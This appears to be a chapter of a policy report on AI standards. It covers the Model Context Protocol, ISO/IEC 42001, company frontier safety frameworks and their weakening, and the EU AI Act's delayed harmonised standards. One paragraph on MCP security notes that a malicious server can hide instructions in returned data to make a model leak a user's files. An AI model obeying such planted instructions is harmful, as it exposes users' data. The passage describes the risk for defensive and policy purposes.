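AI developers quickly adopted a standard that connects their models to other software, even though a competitor wrote it. They have been more hesitant to adopt standards meant to protect other people, and some have weakened their own safety commitments.

### The Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself can only produce an answer, so it needs a connection to another program to check a calendar or search a company's records. Until late 2024, developers mostly built these connections one at a time. Linking 10 AI applications to 100 tools this way could take 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

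Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A program that offers a tool is a "server", and the part of the AI application that contacts it is a "client". The protocol specifies how the client gets a list of what a server offers, how it requests an action such as sending an email, and what form the reply takes. It doesn't cover how the model selects a tool. A server built for Claude can therefore also work with ChatGPT.

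OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, Google did the same in April, and Microsoft added it to its Copilot products that year. By December, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), and its software kits had over 97 million downloads a month. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

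Anthropic's rivals had little reason to reject MCP. Supporting it took some engineering, but a company that didn't would have had to persuade thousands of toolmakers to write a second version of their tools for its models. The main risk was that Anthropic might steer the protocol towards its own products. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely shared software. The fund's eight initial top-tier members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

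The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 more members and a board chair, David Nalley. The board controls the budget, while MCP's maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol.

In July 2026 the maintainers prepared the biggest revision of MCP so far. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the original design suited one application communicating with a program on the same computer over a lasting connection. Large online services spread requests across many machines, which is awkward if one machine has to keep track of each session, so the new version drops sessions. Developers have to rewrite some working software, but they have good reason to do so if the products they want to connect with are also adopting the new version.

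A second protocol, A2A, lets AI agents find one another and hand over tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports that IBM merged its rival protocol into Google's by August, and that more than 150 organisations now support A2A.

MCP also includes security rules, which are harder to enforce. A malicious server can hide instructions in the data it returns and cause a model to leak a user's files. The 2025 versions of the specification called for applications to get the user's consent before running a tool, but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this. An application that skips the consent step can still connect. Do Not Track had the same weakness, although application makers have a stronger interest in protecting their own customers than advertisers had in obeying that signal. The 2026 revision of MCP tightens the rules on how servers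 check who is making a request.

AI agents have quickly made part of the research out of date, because they are far more useful when they can reach other people's software. In 2025 Roberts and Ziosi wrote that there had been comparatively little demand for standards to connect advanced AI systems, because different companies' systems rarely needed to work together. Mueller and Yoo similarly argued that year that AI depends much less than the internet does on worldwide uniformity. This is still true of the models themselves, since Claude can answer a question without Gemini, but it is no longer true of agents. The success of MCP does support Roberts and Ziosi's broader argument that companies adopt compatibility standards without much encouragement.

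### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI, in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must have an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the risks its systems pose to others, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The standard sets no minimum level of safety for a model and doesn't prohibit any particular kind of model. An organisation can leave out any of the controls recommended in the standard's annex if it explains why.

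Amazon Web Services announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Roberts and Ziosi describe the standard as an exception to the generally low uptake of international AI standards. They found no public data on which organisations had adopted which standards, so the size of the exception is unclear.

Commercial reasons help explain the relative success of certification in AI management. Corporate customers often ask suppliers for a certificate in information security, and one in AI management can address similar concerns. Getting certified mainly requires staff time and auditors' fees. Certifying the organisation also avoids a problem that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees raised about certifying models, which change so often that a certificate might soon be out of date. This does not show that developers would accept a standard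 that made them delay a profitable product.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's plan for managing the most serious risks of its models, such as substantial help for someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for dangerous abilities. If the model reaches a set threshold, the company has to add specified safeguards before releasing it or, under the strictest frameworks, before training it further.

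Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four more companies signed later, but by the end of 2025 only about a dozen of the 20 had published a framework.

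The frameworks have had some effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping with weapons, so it added filters to block dangerous requests and strengthened its protection against theft of the model. The filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

Promises to hold back have been less durable. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said in its revised framework that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

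Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but the company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for some safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The new policy commits Anthropic to publish risk reports and separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

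Anthropic may be right about what would happen if it paused alone, but every other developer could make the same argument, as each firm can in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back as long as others do can work, as in the earlier coalition of five firms, but such promises restrain nobody if every developer is waiting for the others to hold back first.

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and signatories to the EU's code of practice make a similar commitment. But under the California law, each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore legally weaken a commitment it finds too burdensome.

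### Why protective standards struggle

Roberts and Ziosi's evidence on incentives comes from interviews with 50 experts. They chose people with different interests, including people who write formal standards, members of competing organisations such as business consortia, and people in companies and governments that would have to use the standards. One interviewee said that some standards-makers see every problem as a job for ISO. The interviews concentrated on unfair bias in language models, so they are weaker evidence about dangers such as weapons. They also record what well-placed people believe about uptake, which may differ from actual uptake.

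The interviewees mostly blamed weak incentives. In some industries one dominant buyer, such as Walmart, can insist that suppliers get certified, but AI developers' customers are spread across the whole economy. Companies also face too much guidance, and participants described feeling overwhelmed by the number of options. Government safety institutes, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of leading developers, all produce documents that serve much the same purpose as formal standards.

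Developers that don't need a standard have little reason to help write it. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal standards bodies, while some older technology companies had a lot of influence there. One interviewee said those older companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. OpenAI did help found the Agentic AI Foundation, so it isn't opposed to standards in general.

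Even willing participants may disagree about what protection means. Under an American rule of thumb for discrimination, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 percent of male applicants, hiring less than 40 percent of female applicants is a warning sign. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom.

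Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, observed that technical experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily worked together on technical AI standards, while governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. She attributes the difference to who takes part, what issue they discuss and what "game" they play, but describes her empirical analysis as preliminary.

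All three factors vary together in this comparison, so it is hard to say which matters most. Experts discussing technical questions might cooperate because they are experts or because the questions are technical. Roberts and Ziosi's interviews help a little because they cover experts dealing with an ethical question, and many of those experts doubted that standards bodies were equipped for it. This suggests that replacing diplomats with engineers would not be enough.

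Governments have since agreed on more ethical language than one might expect from the 2023 study, and they have agreed more easily when they did not have to give anything up. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. The United States and China both co-sponsored it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined.

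### Effects on investment

If protective standards impose costs and compatibility standards don't, the two might affect company spending differently. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, looked for this difference by comparing companies' investment with the number of AI-related standards that international committees published. They used 201,833 annual records of companies around the world from 2017 to 2022.

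Successful companies may lobby for more standards, so it would be hard to tell cause from effect in a simple comparison. To address this, Canayaz and Wang used the UN Security Council, where ten of the 15 seats rotate between countries on two-year terms. Earlier research had found that countries receive more American aid while they hold one of these seats. Canayaz and Wang reasoned that such countries would also be more supportive in ISO committees led by the United States, Britain or France, which have permanent seats. Those committees did publish more standards when more of their members were on the council, and this increase should have had nothing to do with local companies' plans.

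They estimated that, among companies in the lead country, a one-standard-deviation rise in the number of standards increased capital spending by 0.11 standard deviations and research and development (R&D) by 0.28. They then divided the standards by subject. The table below shows the estimated effect of multiplying the number of standards on a subject by about 2.7, in percentage points of a company's total assets.

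| Type of standard | Capital spending | R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Data interchange | +0.31 | +1.00 |
| Privacy | −2.76 (could be chance) | −9.36 |
| Ethics and accountability | −3.72 (could be chance) | −7.63 (could be chance) |

The results for data interchange and privacy are what one would expect from the distinction between compatibility and protective standards. Canayaz and Wang say in their summary that both societal and privacy frameworks discourage investment. However, only the effect of privacy standards on R&D is statistically clear.

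Even that result is doubtful. A rise of one standard deviation in privacy standards, which is a fairly ordinary increase, supposedly cuts R&D by 0.61 standard deviations, or about 6 percent of a company's assets. The average company in the sample spent only 5.3 percent of its assets on R&D, so the estimated cut is larger than its entire R&D spending.

The opposite effects of interchange and privacy standards also come from a single pattern. Companies in the lead countries spent more on R&D in years when more committee members were on the Security Council, and the method attributes this increase to whichever category of standard it is testing. Interchange standards became more common in those years, so their estimated effect on R&D is positive, while privacy standards must have become less common, since their estimated effect is negative. The data can't show which of these effects is real,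 or whether either is.

Separate estimates for individual committees add to the doubt. Standards from an interoperability committee were associated with higher R&D, but those from the data interchange committee were associated with lower R&D and lower capital spending.

The study also defines AI very broadly. It covers 5,456 standards going back to 1972, of which 1,771 came from one committee on industrial data and only 16 from the ISO/IEC committee dedicated to AI. Its data end in 2022, before any company had published a frontier safety framework. The findings are consistent with the view that protective standards cost companies money, but they are only weak evidence for it.

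### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo know that standards are voluntary and often imperfect, but think they are the best available way to govern AI. They argue against rejecting standards for falling short of an ideal that no government could achieve either. It is more useful to compare standards bodies and legislatures as they actually work.

Much of their argument is that the people who build AI systems see failures first and know which remedies work. Governments struggle to hire these people, since by 2024 some companies were offering new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. They also argue that expertise in one use of AI doesn't transfer easily to another, so a few generalists at a central agency could not supervise both medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

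Private standards also let companies experiment. Many people expected Bluetooth to connect home devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and won that market. If a regulator had required Bluetooth, companies would have had to keep using it until the regulator changed the rule. Standards bodies can also compete with each other. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers grew tired of slow debates at the IETF and set up W3C.

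Speed matters more in a field that changes as fast as AI. A bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing. Mueller and Yoo say that private bodies can respond sooner because their members make such advances themselves and don't need new legal powers to change a standard. MCP was revised four times in its first 20 months, which supports their claim.

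Finally, Mueller and Yoo argue that standards can apply across borders more easily than laws. A company can build one system to a widely accepted specification instead of a different version for each country. Treaties could harmonise national laws more thoroughly, but they expect negotiations to be slow and prone to deadlock, as talks on data and privacy have been.

This is a strong case for letting engineers write detailed specifications, but a weaker one for leaving compliance to companies, because knowing more about what a safe system requires doesn't make anyone pay for it. Wi-Fi and the web spread because users wanted compatible products. Mueller and Yoo accept that other standards, such as one against algorithmic bias, may cost a company money without any immediate benefit, and they give three reasons why companies might follow them anyway.

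### The threat of regulation

Their main reason is that companies will adopt strict standards to avoid stricter laws. They cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), who found that American companies reduced toxic emissions more where environmental groups had more members, which the researchers took as a sign that regulation was more likely. But federal law already required those companies to report their emissions, so legislators and campaigners could see who was improving.

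A threat to regulate a whole industry also has a weakness, because each firm can do better by leaving compliance to the others. In the ten-firm example, suppose a protective standard costs each firm 4 to follow. If no firm follows it, there is a 50 percent chance of a law that would cost every firm 20. Each firm that complies lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, which saves every firm, including itself, 1 on average. A firm that complies therefore spends 4 to save itself 1. If all ten complied, each would spend 4 to avoid an expected loss of 10 and be 6 better off. These are the same payoffs as in the earlier limit on pollution, so the threat of regulation has produced another prisoner's dilemma.

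The threat of a law works better when there are only a few large firms. If one firm's decision changed the chance of a law by more than 20 percentage points, that firm would gain by complying even if no others did. The biggest AI developers, whose conduct attracts much political attention, may have that much influence. A government could also aim the threat at individual firms, for instance by promising to inspect only those that ignore the standard.

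Firms share an interest in complying only if the threat of a law is credible. If the chance of a law is only 10 percent to begin with, full compliance could save each firm at most 2, which is half of what compliance costs. The firms would then have no reason to organise themselves, however much they trusted one another.

The threat of regulation in the United States has varied a good deal in credibility. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1 in July, and California passed its law on safety frameworks that September. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A company planning several years ahead could not have known what rules to expect. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it cited the political climate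 as one of its reasons. This is one case, and competition might have led Anthropic to the same decision under any government.

Mueller and Yoo want a smaller role for regulators, whom they consider too slow and too poorly informed to write good rules for AI, but they also rely on companies fearing what those regulators might do. These views are compatible, because companies may fear a clumsy law more than a well-designed one. But the government would still need enough expertise to tell whether a standard was adequate and whether companies were following it, so it could not save as much on supervision as Mueller and Yoo hope.

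### Liability and reputation

Their second reason is that existing law applies to AI. An employer that uses AI to choose staff must still obey discrimination law, and a developer whose carelessness injures someone may have to pay damages. Having followed a recognised standard can help the developer defend itself.

Liability has an advantage over the general threat of regulation because it falls on the company that caused the harm. Companies sued over teenagers' suicides have since changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after one family sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Such cases have an identifiable victim and a record of what the chatbot wrote.

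Liability is a weaker incentive when the harm is hard to trace or larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and removes a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage. On average it prevents $500 million of damage, so it is well worth taking. But a company with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves the company only $50 million on average, which gives it a financial reason to skip the precaution. The largest developers have much more to lose, but smaller ones may not.

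The third reason is reputation. Mueller and Yoo imagine companies moving to a lenient standards body while academics and campaigners stay behind and write a stricter standard. The companies would then risk a public backlash. This depends on the academics and campaigners having the time and money to produce a credible alternative, which Roberts and Ziosi's interviews give reason to doubt. The public would also have to notice which standard the companies chose. ISO/IEC 42001 cost 199 Swiss francs (about $250) in 2025, so few ordinary users are likely to have read it.

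Anthropic's change in February 2026 was a fairly public test, since the company had built much of its reputation on safety and the press covered the decision widely. Investors still put in another $65 billion later, at a valuation of $965 billion. They may have cared more about the company's rapidly growing sales, or agreed with its reasoning.

Where all three pressures are weak, developers still have reason to keep precautions that benefit their own business, like protecting a model from theft or getting certified if customers ask for it. They are most likely to drop commitments that would let a competitor get ahead, such as delaying a release or pausing training.

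A private gatekeeper can sometimes make up for a weak government. In 2017 Google decided that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting the security certificates Symantec had issued to websites, because Symantec had not followed the industry's rules for checking them. Symantec sold its certificate business within months. Google didn't need a law to do this, because websites have little use for a certificate that the most popular browser rejects. The cloud companies that supply computing power might enforce standards for AI in the same way. But Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would be imposing costly rules on companies they partly own.

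## What happens when an AI law depends on standards that are not yet written?

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, but leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies, which missed two deadlines. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed most of the duties for "high-risk" systems by 12 to 16 months, days before they were due to begin, partly because the standards were not ready.

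### From a legal duty to a standard

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its use can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify how accurate software for sorting job applications must be or how to measure its accuracy.

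Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the steps in this process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a formal request to a recognised European standards body. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
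2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts the standard. The draft then goes out for public comment, and the national bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
4. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. It is now a harmonised standard with legal effect.
5. From then on, authorities presume that a provider following the standard has met the duties it covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

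A provider can comply without following the standard, but it then has to show that its own method is good enough. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). Suppose following the standard would cost a company €300,000, while its own method would cost €200,000 but carry a 5 percent chance of rejection. If rejection would cost €4 million in fines and lost sales, the company's own method would cost €400,000 on average, so the company follows the standard even though it doesn't have to.

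Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product's compliance if it has followed the relevant harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer that puts high-risk AI in such a product can do this only if it has also applied standards covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. If some of those standards are still missing when the duties begin, the manufacturer will need an outside assessor.

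The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or produce something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its alternative is at least equivalent.

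In February 2026, after JTC 21 had missed both drafting deadlines, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power. It preferred to help the committee finish and perhaps issue guidance in the meantime, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. The Commission values standards because they reflect current technical knowledge and a consensus among those who will use them. But because it is reluctant to use its fallback power, that power puts little pressure on the committee to finish.

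### Quality management

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing, testing and monitoring their products. It lists 13 elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for managing data, and a way to report serious incidents. Under the Digital Omnibus, providers should implement these in proportion to their size, without lowering the level of protection.

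Two international standards already dealt with similar subjects. ISO 9001 covers quality management in any industry, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. Britain's national standards body, BSI (2026), compared both with the requirements of Article 17.

| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 provides | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
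| Design controls and tests for each AI system | General rules on making products | Requirements for processes, with optional controls |
| Procedures for managing data | Nothing | Optional controls |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 because the standard and the Act had different aims and different ideas of "risk". An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 starts from its own objectives and has some freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. The Act addresses harm to people outside the organisation, who may disagree about which risks are acceptable. World trade rules make an exception for unsuitable international standards, so the EU was free to use a different one.

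JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, led the working group. According to iTeh Standards, the draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025 (*prEN 18286*, 2026) and the approval vote closed on 11 June 2026 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

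The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the citation gives providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption does not cover the rest of the Act. A company that follows EN 18286 can show that it has a procedure for testing its recruitment software, but it still has to show that the software is accurate enough and that the training data were suitable. The standards on those subjects are unfinished.

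### The delay

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. It covered ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the first deadline was April 2025. In June 2025, the Commission updated the request to match the final law and moved the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

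By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the measures allowed some drafts to skip the final vote if the national bodies had already approved them at the comment stage. A year later, EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited.

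The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. It set new dates for two groups of systems.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in a listed area, such as recruitment, credit or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

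The law's preamble cites late standards, late guidance and delays in appointing the national authorities that would enforce the Act as reasons for the change. Politics probably mattered too, since the Commission had presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules and make European companies more competitive. If the standards had been ready on time, the case for postponement would have been weaker, but there might still have been pressure for it.

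The postponement also exempts some systems beyond the new deadlines. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool to private employers after the duties begin in December, without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

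In November 2025, the Commission first proposed delaying the duties until some months after it decided that enough standards and guidance were available, but no later than the dates that eventually became law. The Parliament and the member states removed this trigger and kept only the final dates. The trigger would have protected companies from having to comply without standards, but it would also have let companies on the drafting committees put off their own duties by slowing the work. This could have happened without intent, because a company that gains from delay may simply feel less urgency about resolving a disagreement.

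Waiting for standards may not have been necessary, because the AI Act's duties are legally complete without them. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018 with many details unsettled, and courts and regulators have been settling those details since. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also began on schedule in August 2025, without any harmonised standards.

The case for waiting is that each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged those guesses differently. Small companies are also less able than large ones to pay lawyers to reduce this uncertainty. The EU could instead have kept the original dates and promised to be lenient with companies that made an honest attempt to comply. That would have protected people who apply for jobs or loans to some extent sooner, but it would also have led to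 more disputes over what the law required.

### Private committees and public rights

In *European standardization in flux*, the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the EU. It wants private experts to write detailed rules because legislators lack the expertise and can't easily keep laws up to date. But it also wants to keep control of the details that are political, such as how to define discrimination by a machine.

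Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's criteria. A tool that picks those 80 people makes no errors by those criteria. Yet it selects women at only 60 percent of the rate for men, well below the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign. The tool would pass a bias standard that compared error rates but fail one that compared selection rates. Engineers can calculate either measure, but choosing between them means deciding what counts as fair treatment.

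Defenders of the system usually argue that public authorities have the last word. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard. Once a standard is cited, the Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A provider's customers and the people affected by its AI system can still argue in court about what the Act itself means.

The Commission has been less clear about how far it accepts responsibility. In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. But in 2016, in a case about faulty crushed stone in a Dublin building, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, partly because the Commission closely monitors how standards bodies write them.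 When the Ombudsman asked about this ruling, the Commission acknowledged that it plays a central role before, during and after drafting.

Seven Commission officials now follow JTC 21's work as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote and don't write the text. Hennessy and Mügge, who drew on documents, conferences and ten interviews, find that the EU has been unusually active in these discussions, especially over fundamental rights. Its methods range from funding and persuasion to withdrawing a body's authority. They warn that using these methods too freely could damage trust in European standardisation, whose appeal depends partly on its independence.

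The Commission says that it checks whether a standard meets the law's aims and leaves the technical content to experts. This division is workable for a standard on the strength of bolts. But in a standard on how to measure bias, the technical content largely determines whether the law's aims are met, so the Commission has to judge that content too.

Roberts and Ziosi's advice to leave the newest issues to faster bodies would not solve this problem either. A text from a faster body could guide providers but would not by itself give them the presumption of conformity.

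### Access to the text and the committee

People should be able to read a standard that is part of the law, but standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copies. iTeh Standards offers EN 18286 for sale, and Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), sold its edition of the draft from €149.80.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice decided a case brought by two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that had asked the Commission for standards on toy safety. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they have legal effects and people must be able to know the law. The Commission accepts that it must provide harmonised standards on request, but argues that this duty starts only once the Official Journal has cited a standard. On that view, the ruling covers EN 18286 but not the drafts on accuracy or bias.

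Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for the agendas and minutes of a JTC 21 working group and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that it didn't hold them. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Under their rules, working documents should stay within the organisations involved. The Commission later added, in its reply to the Ombudsman, that publishing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

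The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with that answer. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly and is working to involve civil society, according to her office's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She can't force the Commission to act, but she encouraged it to use its powers to make the drafting more open, and published that request on 27 November in her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

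Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices. The draft doesn't show which options the committee rejected or who argued against them.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answered by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities.

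That figure is hard to verify, because the Commission has no official statistics on the committee and the questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with industry clients. A head count also doesn't measure how much work each person can do. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that companies can pay for far more hours than civil-society groups can.

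The EU tries to reduce the imbalance by giving about €4.2 million a year in total to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups in standard-setting. The money has to cover every industry, but it has had some effect on AI. The small-business association led the work on EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer group ANEC contributed to it from the start. The trade unions lead a group on making the committee more inclusive.

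Corporate Europe Observatory suggested that the committee follow the conflict-of-interest rules the Commission uses for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that these rules would exclude companies that build AI systems and leave the committee without much of the knowledge it needs. That is a good reason not to ban those companies, but it doesn't justify withholding their names. Again citing CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, the Commission said someone would have to assess the effect on their business model before the committee's membership and working papers could be published.

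### The code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers must document how the models work and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these duties and relied on a code of practice instead.

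The Commission appointed independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others took part. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties applied. Unlike the chair of a standards committee, the experts did not need a vote of national bodies to approve their text. The process drew complaints about industry influence because model developers had their own workshops with the experts.

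More than two dozen companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers were on the first list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. A signatory can show compliance by following the code, and the Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories do so. A company that hasn't signed has to show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. It has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026.

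This pressure falls on each developer separately, so it is stronger than a vague threat to regulate the whole industry. It still did not persuade Meta, which evidently preferred to defend its own approach.

Only harmonised standards and common specifications can provide a presumption of conformity, so signing the code does not. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

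A text written quickly can leave much open to interpretation. One commitment in the code requires developers of the most capable models to decide who in the company is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how companies should interpret this commitment and gave them a checklist.

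### Speed

ISO lets its committees choose a timetable of 18 to 36 months for developing a standard. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes about six years on average. These figures exaggerate the difference, because ISO's are targets and the Commission's is based on actual times. EN 18286 took 41 months from the first request to its citation.

EN 18286 was developed fairly quickly for a European standard. The AI Act's timetable was the larger problem, since it allowed less than two years to write a set of standards on subjects that no European committee had handled before, while the law itself was still changing. At the average pace, a standard requested in May 2023 would have been finished in 2029, after even the Act's postponed duties had begun.

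In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the system and cut the average time to produce a standard to four years. Prompt Media (2026), a Romanian news outlet, reports that the plan would set clearer deadlines and let the Commission make more use of specifications from outside the recognised bodies. Companies could use some interim results to show compliance before a standard is finished. The plan would also write the court's ruling on access into law and create registers to help people find the texts. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

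A standard requested in May 2023 and completed in four years would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's main high-risk duties were originally supposed to begin. Using interim results might have helped more. Companies could perhaps have relied on the late 2025 draft of EN 18286, almost a year before the Official Journal cited the final version. But they would have risked building their procedures around a text that the committee might still change.

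The code of practice took just over nine months, so the EU can produce detailed rules for AI much faster than its standards system does. The code was faster partly because it covers a small number of developers, most of which already had safety frameworks to build on. The high-risk standards have to work for thousands of companies in fields as different as policing and medical devices, and following them has greater legal effect.

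How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on what it covers. EN 18286 requires a company to have procedures for testing its systems, and those procedures will remain useful when the systems change. A standard that specifies the tests themselves could be obsolete by the time it is finished, particularly if it was designed for software that ranks job applications and companies now use agents that also interview candidates. The standards on accuracy and bias will therefore probably need revising more often than EN 18286, and a committee that takes four years over each version won't be able to keep up.

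## Could one permissive country undercut limits on advanced AI?

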